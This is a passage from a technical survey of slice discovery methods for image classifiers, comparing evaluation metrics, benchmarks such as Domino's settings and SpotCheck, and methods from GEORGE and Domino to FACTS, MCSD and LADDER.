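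The formula also lets one discovered slice be the match for two true slices. If its top ten images are five waterbirds on land and five landbirds on water, it scores 0.5 on each of those true slices, although it has not separated them. No method can score above 0.4 on a true slice with only four images in the test set.

Yenamandra and colleagues chose ten images because a precise set of that size is likely to represent the failure and is small enough for a person to inspect. They also tried longer lists, and on Waterbirds their method's precision stayed fairly stable up to 642 images, which they give as the size of a true slice.

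### Purity and coverage

A good top ten can sit on a poor slice. Konforti and colleagues therefore add matched group frequency (MGF), which uses every member of the matched slice. If $\alpha(i)$ is the discovered slice that Precision@10 paired with true slice $i$, then

$$\text{MGF}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{|S_{\alpha(i)}\cap S^*_i|}{|S_{\alpha(i)}|}$$

In the example, suppose slice 3 has 200 images, of which 20 are landbirds on water. Its MGF is 0.1, regardless of how many of those 20 are in its top ten. If slice 1 has 40 images and 24 are waterbirds on land, its MGF is 0.6, and the method's overall MGF is 0.35. In a real test with an ordinary network on Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues report a Precision@10 of 0.53 for Domino but an MGF of only 0.05.

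Unlike Precision@10, MGF can fall when a method returns an extra slice. Suppose the top ten members of a fourth slice are all landbirds on water, but only 20 of its 1,000 members are. This slice would replace slice 3 as the match, raising Precision@10 to 0.9 and lowering MGF to 0.31.

MGF also depends on which images a method clusters. In the resampled Waterbirds set described earlier, waterbirds on land are 44 of 3,696 images, so a slice drawn at random from the full set would have an MGF of about 0.01 for that group. A method that clusters only the mistakes starts from a higher share, because the classifier misclassifies this group more often. Konforti and colleagues suggest that working only from mistakes is a likely reason for their method's high scores.

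MGF measures the purity of a slice, not how much of the true group the method found. The 20 landbirds on water in slice 3 could be 20 out of 25 or 20 out of 2,000, and the MGF would be 0.1 either way. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that MGF may favour several small slices over one large one, but they consider this desirable because a broad group can contain distinct failures. Among blond men, for example, a classifier might fail on young men and on men with rosy cheeks for different reasons. They reject completeness, a score that is highest when all images from one true group land in the same slice, because it would reward a method for merging such subgroups. However, a user may receive several fragments of one bias and not realise that they belong together.

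Yenamandra and colleagues do measure coverage. For a true slice with $\beta$ images, their slice recall is the share of those images that appear in the first $\beta$ places of the matched slice's ranking. They also report average precision, which takes the precision at each place where a true member appears and averages over all true members:

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{r}P_r\cdot\mathbb{1}[x_r\in S^*]$$

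Here $P_r$ is the share of true members among the first $r$ images. Suppose a true slice has four images, which appear at ranks 1, 2, 5 and 10. Two of them are in the first four ranks, so slice recall is 0.5. The precisions at ranks 1, 2, 5 and 10 are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, so average precision is 0.75.

FACTS, the method of Yenamandra and colleagues, had an average slice recall of 0.34 and an average precision of 0.40 on the version of NICO++ with a 95% correlation, compared with 0.15 and 0.24 for Domino. Its Precision@10 was 0.62, so on average about six of its top ten images belonged to the true slice, but a list as long as the slice contained only about a third of the slice's images.

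A user who doesn't know the bias also has to decide which slices to look at first. To test this, Yenamandra and colleagues sorted the discovered slices by the classifier's accuracy on them, lowest first. They counted a slice as bias-conflicting if at least six of its top ten images were, and computed the average precision of the ordering. FACTS scored 0.97 and Domino 0.92, which suggests that low accuracy is a good guide to which returned slices conflict with the bias. The scores don't account for true slices that a method never found, and a slice could qualify with six images from different bias-conflicting groups.

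### Accuracy after repair

An indirect way to score discovery is to use the discovered slices to retrain the classifier. A developer might give their images more weight in training, or collect more images like them, and then measure worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the class-and-attribute group where the classifier does worst:

$$\text{WGA}=\min_{g}\;P\big(h_\theta(X)=Y\mid G=g\big)$$

In this formula, $G$ is the combination of class and attribute. If worst-group accuracy rises, the discovered slices were useful for the repair. This test is practical because repair is often the reason for looking for a bias.

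Scoring a discovery method by the accuracy gained after repair mixes the quality of the discovery with that of the repair method. A weak repair method can fail to improve accuracy even with perfect slices, and a strong one may not need good slices. JTT, as Yenamandra and colleagues describe it, gives more weight to every training example that an ordinary network misclassified. It can help the worst group without separating the errors into coherent slices, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that anyone has identified the bias. The mitigation results described earlier also show that repair methods rank differently from one dataset to another, so a discovery method's score would depend partly on how well the chosen repair method works on that dataset.

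Controls can partly separate the effect of discovery from the effect of repair. Suppose worst-group accuracy is 60% without repair, 70% when the repair method gives all errors the same extra weight, 80% when it uses the discovered slices, and 85% when it uses the true groups. The discovered slices then add 10 points over weighting all errors equally, compared with 15 for the true groups. Crediting discovery with the full 20-point gain over no repair would overstate its contribution, because the repair method achieves half of that gain without any slices. These results would hold only for that repair method.

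Plumb and colleagues cite evidence that repairing one failure often makes others worse. If the benchmark's annotations don't cover the groups that got worse, worst-group accuracy will not reflect the damage. Konforti and colleagues left the use of repair as a test to future work.

### Domino's generated settings

Scores from two or three datasets are a weak basis for ranking methods, so Eyuboglu and colleagues generated many settings. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe one in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*. They selected 30,000 CelebA images so that wearing a necktie and wearing eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8, then trained a network to detect neckties. The network correctly rejected 99.1% of people without a necktie, but only about half of the people without a necktie who wore eyeglasses. (The post gives 51.9%, but its code computes the error rate for this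 group, which would make the correct figure 48.1%.) Domino then searched the validation images without the eyeglasses labels. In one of its slices, all of the top ten images showed a person with eyeglasses and no necktie, which gives a Precision@10 of 1.

In the full framework, each method fits its slices on validation images and applies them to separate test images, where the best-matching slice provides the score. The total of 1,235 settings counts only those with trained networks:

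| Data | Rare slices | Correlation slices | Noisy-label slices | Total with trained networks | Total with simulated predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 | 1,111 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 | 462 |
| Brain recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 | 1,603 |

Simulating the predictions lets researchers control how badly the "classifier" does. For natural images, Eyuboglu and colleagues set its accuracy to 40% inside the slice and 75% outside, for both positive and negative examples. Scores were often higher with simulated predictions than with trained networks, which tend to have smaller accuracy gaps.

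Earlier methods found the true slice in at most 23% of the 1,235 settings. Domino, which clusters images in a space shared with text, found it in 36%. These percentages depend on how precise a slice must be to count as found, so they are not comparable with an average Precision@10.

The best choice of embedding depended on the type of setting. With simulated predictions on natural images, CLIP's embeddings gave an average Precision@10 of 0.570, 9 points above those of an image-only network called BiT. With trained networks, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own embeddings by nearly 15 points. Their lead over the classifier's embeddings was much smaller for correlation slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a classifier that relies on an attribute will probably keep information about it in its embedding.

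When every method received the same text-linked embeddings, Domino's clustering step averaged 0.639 on rare and noisy-label slices of natural images, about twice the score of the next-best method. On correlation slices, however, it lost to a simple baseline that groups images by true label and predicted label. In the necktie example, one of these groups would contain all the false alarms. If the network relies on eyeglasses, many of those false alarms will be people with eyeglasses and no necktie, so the group will score well.

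That result matters because correlation slices are the ones that reflect a spurious bias, and they make up more than half of the trained settings. The baseline separates kinds of error without using image content or indicating what the images share. So a high Precision@10 on a strong, single bias is weak evidence that a method has recognised the attribute, unless the method also beats this baseline.

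Eyuboglu and colleagues also scored the descriptions that Domino attaches to its slices. They counted a description as correct if it contained the name of the true slice or a synonym from WordNet, a database of related words. On natural images, the top-ranked description was correct in 41.0% of the correlation settings, 39.0% of the noisy-label settings and 34.7% of the rare-slice settings. A correct description appeared in the top ten in 55.4%, 48.7% and 57.4% respectively.

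### SpotCheck

Domino's settings can't show how many of a method's other slices are false alarms, because nobody knows every group on which a trained network fails. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to remove this uncertainty. They generate simple images in which they control every feature that defines a blindspot, their term for an error slice.

Each image has a background and may contain squares, rectangles, circles or text, and the classifier must detect whether a square is present. Each dataset varies six to eight features, such as the colour of the circle or the texture of the background, and each feature takes one of two values with equal probability. A blindspot fixes the values of five to seven features, for example "orange striped squares with orange text on a speckled background". A blindspot that fixes five features covers about one image in 32, and one that fixes seven covers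 about one in 128.

Plumb and colleagues created the blindspots by giving every training image inside them the wrong label and training a ResNet-18 on the data. They confirmed that the network was about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them. They repeated this for 100 combinations of dataset and network, each with one to three blindspots.

A complete answer key can still be ambiguous, because the same set of failures can often be divided in several ways. Suppose a network fails whenever an image has a circle or a grey background. One could list the failures as "circle" and "no circle, grey background", or as "grey background" and "circle, white background". Both lists describe the same images, but a method that returned one would lose marks if the key contained the other. SpotCheck prevents this by requiring any two blindspots to have opposite values on at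 least two features, but benchmarks made from real photographs don't guarantee this separation.

The scoring starts from the purity of each discovered slice, the same ratio that MGF averages. A slice belongs to a blindspot if at least a share $\lambda$ of its images come from it, with $\lambda=0.8$ for the synthetic images. The recall of blindspot $S^*_i$ is the share covered by all the slices that belong to it, taken together:

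$$\text{BR}(S^*_i)=\frac{\Big|\Big(\bigcup_{j:\,|S_j\cap S^*_i|/|S_j|\,\ge\,\lambda}S_j\Big)\cap S^*_i\Big|}{|S^*_i|}$$

Suppose a blindspot has 100 images and a method returns two slices. One has 50 images, 45 of them from the blindspot, and the other has 40 images, 36 of them from the rest of the blindspot. Both slices are 90% pure, and together they cover 81% of the blindspot. Because the slices are pooled, a method can split a blindspot without penalty as long as the pieces are pure and together cover most of it. The discovery rate is the share of blindspots whose recall reaches the threshold $\lambda$. The false discovery rate is the share of returned slices that belong to no blindspot, counting only as far down the method's list as is needed to reach its discovery rate.

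Plumb and colleagues tested Domino and three other methods: Spotlight, which looks for regions of high loss; Barlow, which fits a decision tree; and their own PlaneSpot, which clusters a two-dimensional map of the classifier's embedding. They then repeated the test on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with annotated objects. For this test, they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.5 and could not compute false discoveries.

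| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Plumb and colleagues found that every method did worse as the number of blindspots rose. The methods found a smaller share of the blindspots and returned more false ones, often because they merged several blindspots into one slice. Domino's framework had used networks with a single planted slice, so Plumb and colleagues warn that its results may be too optimistic. Most methods also did poorly on blindspots defined by more features, which are rarer, and all were less likely to find blindspots that depended on the square's position in the image.

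The trends for number and specificity held on photographs, but the discovery rates fell sharply despite the easier threshold. Domino also overtook Spotlight, partly because it uses CLIP, which Plumb and colleagues think suits photographs better than drawn shapes. The synthetic scores therefore poorly predict how often a method will succeed on real images. Scores from different versions of the test are not comparable either. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), for example, reuses SpotCheck with four varying features, fewer than in any of the original datasets.

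SpotCheck has a more basic limitation for testing whether methods find spurious biases, in that no attribute acts as a shortcut to the class, as a water background does in Waterbirds. Its networks fail because they were trained on wrong labels, so in Domino's terms their blindspots are noisy-label slices. Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether blindspots made this way differ from those that arise naturally.

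### Whether the explanation is true

All of these scores compare a method's output with annotations or measure accuracy, and none tests whether the stated explanation is true of the classifier. A slice of waterbirds on land gets the same Precision@10 and MGF whether the method attributes the errors to the trees, the colour green or the size of the birds. Konforti and colleagues gave one group of misclassified women from CelebA to two methods that describe slices in words. One attributed the errors to "native" and the other to "man", but scores based on the images in the group would be identical.

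Domino's naming test scores a description by comparing its words with the name in the dataset's annotations. If eyeglasses tend to appear on older people and the network relies on signs of age, "eyeglasses" would still count as the correct answer. Plumb and colleagues propose checking a description on new images that fit it, which a later study tried with human users. This can confirm that the classifier does worse on the group described. To establish that the named property causes the errors, a researcher would still have to change that property alone, for example by pasting the same bird onto a different background.

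## Earlier methods that cluster errors in an embedding

Most early slice discovery methods follow the same pipeline. A network turns each labelled image into an embedding, an algorithm groups the embeddings, and the method ranks the groups by the classifier's error, highest first. On Waterbirds, an embedding that captures the background should place waterbirds on land close together, and the classifier's low accuracy on them should rank that group near the top. The user then looks at a few typical images from each group and works out what they share.

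It is difficult to make the errors influence the clusters. A simple approach is to append each image's loss to its embedding before clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often misses the underperforming slices, probably because the other dimensions of the embedding have much more influence than the loss. PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, compresses the embedding to two dimensions before adding the classifier's confidence, so that the confidence has more effect on the clusters. Other methods changed the embedding, the clustering or the classifier.

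### Clustering the classifier's own features

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which forms groups without using the classifier's errors. It trains a classifier in the ordinary way, compresses the activations of the layer just before the output, and clusters them separately for each class. The clusters then replace the missing group labels in a second round of training with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group.

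The justification is that a classifier can't perform differently on two subgroups of a class if their features have the same distribution. Within one class the correct answer is fixed, so some region $R$ of the feature space contains all the feature vectors that the final layer misclassifies. The error rate of a subgroup is the probability that its features fall in $R$. For subgroups $a$ and $b$ with feature distributions $P_a$ and $P_b$, it follows that

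$$|\text{err}_a-\text{err}_b| = |P_a(R)-P_b(R)| \le \sup_{R'}|P_a(R')-P_b(R')|$$

The right-hand side measures how far apart the two distributions are, so a large accuracy gap guarantees some separation, but not a clean cluster. Suppose a classifier gets 40% of waterbirds on land wrong and 1% of those on water. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water, so $R$ would hold about 22 and 11 of them, respectively. A third of the images in $R$ would be from the wrong group, and 34 of the waterbirds on land would lie outside it.

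Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and that these small clusters were often the ones with high error. Their method, GEORGE, therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary, then filters out the spurious ones using a score for how well separated the clusters are.

The clusters captured most of the images in the true slices but mixed them with others. In every run on Waterbirds, one cluster contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, with a precision of at least 0.19. At a precision of 0.19, a cluster has about four other waterbirds for each one on land. For blond men in CelebA, the corresponding minimums were 88% and 0.14. This mixing makes the failure look smaller than it is. The ordinary Waterbirds network had an accuracy of 76.8% on its worst cluster but 63.3% on its worst true group.

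When Sohoni and colleagues replaced the classifier's features on CelebA with embeddings from BiT, a pretrained image network, precision rose to at least 0.93. Retraining on the BiT clusters gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 53.7% using the original clusters and 89.3% using the true groups. But on the other datasets, the classifier's own features gave better results than BiT, and GEORGE has no automatic way to choose between the two.

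GEORGE did find one group that nobody had specified in advance. In a set of skin lesion photographs, 48% of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE split the benign images without a patch into further clusters, including one in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose. Such lesions made up less than 7% of each of the other clusters. The cluster matched a real weakness in the classifier, whose AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsy group.

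### Searching for high loss directly

In 2021 d'Eon and colleagues proposed Spotlight, which builds the errors into the search. As Eyuboglu and colleagues describe it, Spotlight places a round, bell-shaped weighting over the embedding space and moves it to where the weighted average loss is highest. If $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $\ell_i$ its loss, the problem is

$$\max_{\mu,\sigma}\;\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),\qquad \sum_i w_i\ge m$$

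Here $\mu$ is the centre of the spotlight, $\sigma$ is its width and $m$ is its minimum size. Without the minimum, the spotlight could shrink onto the single worst image. Eyuboglu and colleagues set $m$ to 2% of the validation images, as d'Eon and colleagues recommend.

That minimum limits what Spotlight can find. On CelebA's validation set, a spotlight must cover the equivalent of 397 images, but only 182 show blond men, so they can make up at most 46% of the slice. Searching only the blond images would avoid this. Spotlight also uses only the loss, which can be equally high for both kinds of error, so a single slice may mix landbirds classified as waterbirds with waterbirds classified as landbirds.

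Jain and colleagues introduced Failure Directions in 2022. According to Yenamandra and colleagues, the method trains a separate support vector machine for each class to distinguish the validation images that the classifier got right from those it got wrong. Each support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets, and an image's distance from that boundary measures how closely it resembles the typical failures of its class.

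Failure Directions ranks the images in each class by a single boundary, so it returns only one failure per class. This suits Waterbirds, where each class has one true slice, but each class in the six-class NICO++ has five. When the ten top-ranked images are shared among five slices, the average Precision@10 can be at most 0.2. Failure Directions scored 0.19 on all three versions of NICO++, close to that maximum. This is weak evidence of success, because five-sixths of the test images in each class conflict with the bias, so ten images drawn at random from a class would average about 0.17.

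### Domino

Domino (2022) embeds each validation image with CLIP, compresses the embeddings to 128 dimensions if they are long, and uses a mixture model to find several slices at once. It then describes the slices in words. It needs only predictions from the classifier, so it also works when the user can't access the classifier's internals.

The clustering step extends the Gaussian mixture model described earlier by giving each cluster a distribution over true labels $y$ and another over predicted labels $\hat y$. The fitting procedure maximises

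$$L(\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{\bar k}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $\phi$ stands for all the parameters and $\bar k$ is the number of clusters. The formula treats embedding, label and prediction as independent within a cluster. It rewards clusters whose members look alike, have the same true label and receive the same prediction, such as waterbirds on land that the classifier calls landbirds.

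The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to appearance. It is needed because $P(z_i\mid S_j)$ combines many dimensions, and small differences in each can multiply into a large one. Suppose an image's embedding is 1,000 times as probable under cluster A as under cluster B, the classifier's prediction is 18 times as probable under B, and the true label is equally probable under both. With $\gamma=1$, A is still favoured by about 56 to 1. With $\gamma=10$, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the prediction contributes a factor of $18^{10}$, over three trillion, so B is favoured instead. They advise lowering $\gamma$ if the slices seem incoherent and raising it if the classifier does well on them.

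When Eyuboglu and colleagues started the fit from a standard clustering of the embeddings, the resulting slices mixed correct and incorrect predictions. They therefore start each cluster almost entirely within one combination of true and predicted label.

Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those in which the labels and the predictions differ most, measured by

$$\sum_{c}\big|\hat p_c^{(j)}-p_c^{(j)}\big|$$

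where $p_c^{(j)}$ is the share of class $c$ among the true labels in cluster $j$ and $\hat p_c^{(j)}$ its share among the predictions. This is a reasonable measure of error only if a cluster contains one kind of mistake. In a cluster that is half waterbirds called landbirds and half landbirds called waterbirds, every prediction is wrong, but both shares are 50% and the measure is zero.

To describe a slice, Domino compares it with a large collection of phrases. For CelebA, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote thirty templates such as "a photo of a ... woman", had a language model fill the gaps in 100,000 ways, and kept the 10,000 most natural results. For ImageNet, they inserted each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into "a photo of ...". Domino averages the embeddings of the images in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase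 whose embedding has the largest dot product with the difference:

$$t^*=\arg\max_{t}\;g_{\text{text}}(t)\cdot\big(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}\big)$$

With the subtraction, the best phrase for a slice of waterbirds should describe how they differ from other waterbirds, when it would otherwise probably be about birds.

CLIP represents X-rays and other specialised images poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues had to train new embeddings for their medical tests. They trained one of these on 89,651 pairs of X-rays and reports. A user without such pairs would have neither the embedding nor the descriptions.

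Domino also reduces the classifier's output to one predicted label. A classifier might give a waterbird on land a 51% probability of being a waterbird and one on water a 99% probability. Both predictions are correct, so Domino treats them alike and can separate the two images only by their CLIP embeddings. It ignores the difference in probability, which may be a sign that the background misled the classifier. On correlation slices, as described earlier, Domino's mixture did worse than grouping images by true and predicted label.

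### FACTS

FACTS (2023) takes up this loss of information and adds a step before the clustering. Yenamandra and colleagues observe that an ordinary network learns some features of the object as well as the shortcut, which blurs the difference between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images. They therefore train a second network that relies on the shortcut as heavily as possible. Its training objective adds a large penalty on the size of the network's weights $W$ to the usual classification loss:

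$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathcal{L}_{CE}(h_W(x),y)\big]+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_2$$

A high value of $\lambda$ (heavy weight decay) restricts the network to simple rules, and FACTS assumes that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the class. FACTS thus deliberately uses the drop in worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues saw with a strong penalty on Waterbirds. Training also samples equally from each class so that the network doesn't simply predict the largest one.

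To choose $\lambda$ without knowing the bias, Yenamandra and colleagues train networks with several values, keep each network at the point where its training accuracy peaks, and choose the value for which the probability of the correct label has the highest variance within a class. The variance is zero if a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every image in a class, and about 0.03 if it gives 0.9 on the 95% that fit the shortcut and 0.1 on the rest.

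Next, FACTS fits a separate mixture model for each class on the validation images. It uses the CLIP embedding $z_i$ and the amplified network's logits $b_i$, the scores for every class before the network converts them into probabilities:

$$L(\phi)=\sum_i\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(b_i\mid S_j)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ balances the logits against the embedding.

Yenamandra and colleagues tested the amplification step on the version of NICO++ with a 95% correlation. They ranked the training images of each class by the probability of the correct label, lowest first, and measured how well the ranking put bias-conflicting images at the top. The average precision was 0.14 with an ordinary network and 0.31 with an amplified one. The best of the other ways of strengthening the bias, retraining only the final layer, reached 0.25. Stopping training at the ideal moment would have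 given 0.36, but choosing that moment requires knowing which images are bias-conflicting.

The comparison uses training images, which puts the ordinary network at a disadvantage. The amplified network's training accuracy differed by 23 percentage points between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, but the ordinary network's differed by only 0.1 points, which left almost no errors for the ranking to use. An ordinary network's errors would be more informative on held-out images.

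Evidence from held-out images comes from the clustering step. The table shows Precision@10 on the test set for different inputs to the mixture model.

| Input to the mixture model | Precision@10, NICO++ at 95% |
|---|---|
| Predicted label alone | 0.26 |
| CLIP embedding with logits from an ordinary network | 0.36 |
| CLIP embedding alone | 0.38 |
| CLIP embedding with predicted label | 0.38 |
| Logits alone | 0.58 |
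| CLIP embedding with logits (FACTS) | 0.62 |

Adding the predicted label or an ordinary network's logits to CLIP brought no gain. The improvement required the logits of an amplified network, which alone did nearly as well as the full method. CLIP, which is meant to make the slices coherent, added only 0.04.

The design of the dataset probably explains much of this. Each of the six contexts in NICO++ is paired with one of the six classes, so a network that relies on context will give a bird on water a high score for "ship" and a bird on rock a high score for "mammal". Its six logits then work almost as six context detectors, and clustering them recovers the contexts. A shortcut that isn't tied to its own class would show up less clearly in the logits. In a two-class task, the logits could do little to separate several contexts, and the clustering would depend more on CLIP.

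Yenamandra and colleagues limit their claims to correlation biases and tested only one type of network. The amplification also depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than the object. If the shortcut is a subtle texture and the object has a simple shape, heavy weight decay could suppress the shortcut instead. The validation set has only 1,979 images for 216 clusters (36 per class), or about nine images per cluster.

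FACTS also clusters with the outputs of its amplified network, which nobody intends to use as a classifier. Yenamandra and colleagues show bias-conflicting images that the ordinary network classified correctly, apparently from the object itself, but the amplified network did not. They consider it useful to find under-represented groups even when a network has memorised them. But a developer who wants to know where an existing classifier fails still has to check that classifier's accuracy on each slice.

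### Masking the image before clustering

CLIP embeds the whole picture, including parts that had no influence on the classifier. In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) remove those parts before embedding the image. They compute a heatmap with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients in a network's last convolutional layer to estimate how much each region contributed to the prediction. They multiply the image by the heatmap, discard anything below a threshold, and pass the rest to CLIP. Domino or FACTS then runs as before. They also applied the masking to Bias-to-Text, a method that works from image captions.

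Marani and colleagues checked whether heatmaps reveal biases by using a segmentation model to outline the hair and the face in CelebA photographs. The classifier was supposed to detect blond hair. On bias-conflicting images, its heatmaps overlapped much more with the face, which indicates sex, the spurious attribute.

Masking improved slice discovery modestly, raising Precision@10 by 4 to 6 points for FACTS on the versions of NICO++ and by at most 3 points for Domino on any dataset. Marani and colleagues also adjusted the threshold for each dataset. They suggest starting at 0.5, but adjusting the threshold is harder when the bias is unknown.

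Masking can't help with a cue that has no location. Marani and colleagues give the example of a shift in overall brightness caused by a different scanner. Like any heatmap, the mask also shows only which region mattered, so CLIP still receives everything in a highlighted face, relevant or not.

### Making coherence part of the objective

The mixture models hope for coherence as a by-product of clustering. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure it and optimise it directly. Their method, MCSD, links each validation image to its ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's space. With $q_{ij}=1$ if image $j$ is among the ten nearest neighbours of image $i$, and 0 otherwise, the compactness of a slice $\hat S$ is

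$$MC(\hat S)=\frac{1}{|\hat S|}\sum_{i,j\in\hat S}q_{ij}$$

This is the average number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice, so it runs from 0 to 10. MCSD gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that make loss and compactness jointly as large as possible:

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_j\,q_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n$$

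In this formula, $\lambda$ is the weight given to coherence and $\alpha$ is the largest share of the $n$ images that a slice may contain. The classifier was 76.4% accurate on the blond people in CelebA. Within this group, setting $\lambda$ to 0 gave a slice with 27.8% accuracy and a compactness of 2.9, while setting it to 2 gave a slice with 33.8% accuracy and a compactness of 8.1. The second slice was slightly less severe, but a person could recognise the group because the sampled images were all of men.

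Among people who are not blond, MCSD returned women in photographs with a vintage look, which CelebA does not annotate. Because the method needs only a loss for each image, Yu and colleagues could also apply it to a detector of pedestrians and traffic lights, where the slices consisted of night scenes. On the public part of Domino's test framework, MCSD had a higher Precision@10 than Domino for all three kinds of slice.

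MCSD finds one slice per run, so the user must remove that slice and run the method again to find another. The user also sets a limit on the slice's size. Yu and colleagues prove that the best solution always reaches this limit, so a slice keeps growing even after it has absorbed the true group. Their limit of 5% allowed about 153 of the 3,056 blond validation images, close to the 182 blond men among them. With a limit of 30%, accuracy on the slice rose to 67.7%, not far below the average for blond people. They chose the limit from experience and leave a better rule to future work.

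### What a phrase from CLIP describes

MCSD leaves the user to name each slice, while Domino picks a phrase to describe it. Domino chooses the phrase using the images' embeddings, the class average and the embeddings of the candidate phrases. The classifier affects this choice only by influencing which images are in the slice. If two classifiers fail on the same slice of waterbirds for different reasons, Domino will return the same phrase for both, and that phrase could describe the photographs accurately without explaining why either classifier fails.

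A developer can sometimes improve a classifier by knowing which group it gets wrong, without knowing which features it relied on, such as jawlines, hair length or make-up. Yu and colleagues simulated a developer who sees that a slice consists of blond men and collects more pictures of them. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% after adding the same number of random images.

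Knowing why a classifier makes errors helps a user predict its failures on other images. FACTS captions the images in each slice with a CLIP-based model and names the slice after the most frequent keyword. It named one slice of birds "sunset". NICO++ has no sunset context, but it has dim lighting, which co-occurs with plants in the training data. If the network was responding to the dim light, it would also fail on birds in a shaded wood or a dark barn, and a user who looked for sunsets would miss those failures.

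## Methods that describe failures in words

Domino and FACTS first form a slice and then describe it in words, but the description can be useless. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites an example from an earlier study, "a photo of skiing at sandal". Several newer methods use words from the start. Some caption the images and look for words associated with errors, some record a fixed list of attributes for every image, and some search for words that make the classifier predict a class.

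### Captions of the misclassified images

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) introduced Bias-to-Text in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. A captioning model captions each validation image, and the method collects the most common keywords from the captions of misclassified images. For waterbirds misclassified as landbirds, these captions might mention a bird, a branch and a forest.

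A common keyword may have nothing to do with the errors, since "bird" appears in captions of correctly classified images too. Bias-to-Text therefore uses CLIP to compare each keyword $a$ with the misclassified images $D_{wrong}$ and the correctly classified images $D_{correct}$ of the same class:

$$s(a)=\text{sim}(a,D_{wrong})-\text{sim}(a,D_{correct}),\qquad \text{sim}(a,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\cos\big(f_{image}(x),f_{text}(a)\big)$$

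If "bird" has an average similarity of 0.25 to both the misclassified and the correctly classified waterbirds, its score is 0. If "forest" has an average similarity of 0.24 to the misclassified waterbirds and 0.21 to the others, its score is 0.03, which suggests that the classifier is more likely to misclassify waterbirds pictured in forests.

The score averages over all the errors in a class, so a keyword that fits only a small share of them will score low even if it explains those errors perfectly. A high score also doesn't distinguish a spurious bias from a rare or difficult subgroup. If a classifier fails on small birds because they are hard to see, "small" could score high.

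### Hypotheses from a language model

Single keywords lose the relations between things. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, demonstrate this with an artificial dataset in which every image of one class has a yellow box to the left of a red box, while the other class has the boxes in random positions. The words "yellow", "red" and "box" fit both classes equally well, and only a longer description can express the arrangement. Their method, LADDER, works with whole sentences and asks a language model what the sentences have in common:

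1. It learns a projection $\pi$ that maps the classifier's internal representation $\Phi(x)$ of an image into CLIP's space.
2. Within one class, it subtracts the average projection of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones:
$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\,[\pi(\Phi(x))\mid \text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}\,[\pi(\Phi(x))\mid \text{wrong}]$$
3. It retrieves the sentences whose embeddings have the largest dot product with $\Delta$. For photographs, it takes 200 sentences from automatically generated captions.
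4. GPT-4o, which receives only these sentences and no images, proposes attributes that the classifier may rely on and writes several test sentences for each one.
5. The average embedding of the test sentences serves as a direction for the attribute. Images that score below a threshold along this direction count as lacking the attribute, and they form an error slice if their error rate is at least 10 percentage points above that of the whole class.

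LADDER retrieves sentences that describe what the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack, the reverse of the keywords in Bias-to-Text. For waterbirds, it retrieved sentences about gulls and ducks in or beside the ocean. For landbirds, all five sentences that Ghosh and colleagues print mention a bamboo forest.

LADDER also recovered the chest-drain bias that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found with a radiologist's help. For X-rays of collapsed lungs, it retrieved sentences that mention chest tubes. The sentences came from radiology reports in MIMIC-CXR, a different collection from the X-rays, so the method doesn't need a report for each image. Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model metadata, such as the patient's age and the image file's header, because preparing the data can introduce a bias that no caption would mention.

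The projection ties LADDER's words more closely to the classifier than Domino's, which depend only on CLIP's features for the images. But the projection may also add information that the classifier's features lack. If most waterbirds in the images used to fit $\pi$ are over water, the projection can learn to map the features of a waterbird to CLIP's features for water, even for a classifier that ignores the background. LADDER's last step guards against some false hypotheses by checking the error rate, but an attribute that merely accompanies the real cause would still pass this check.

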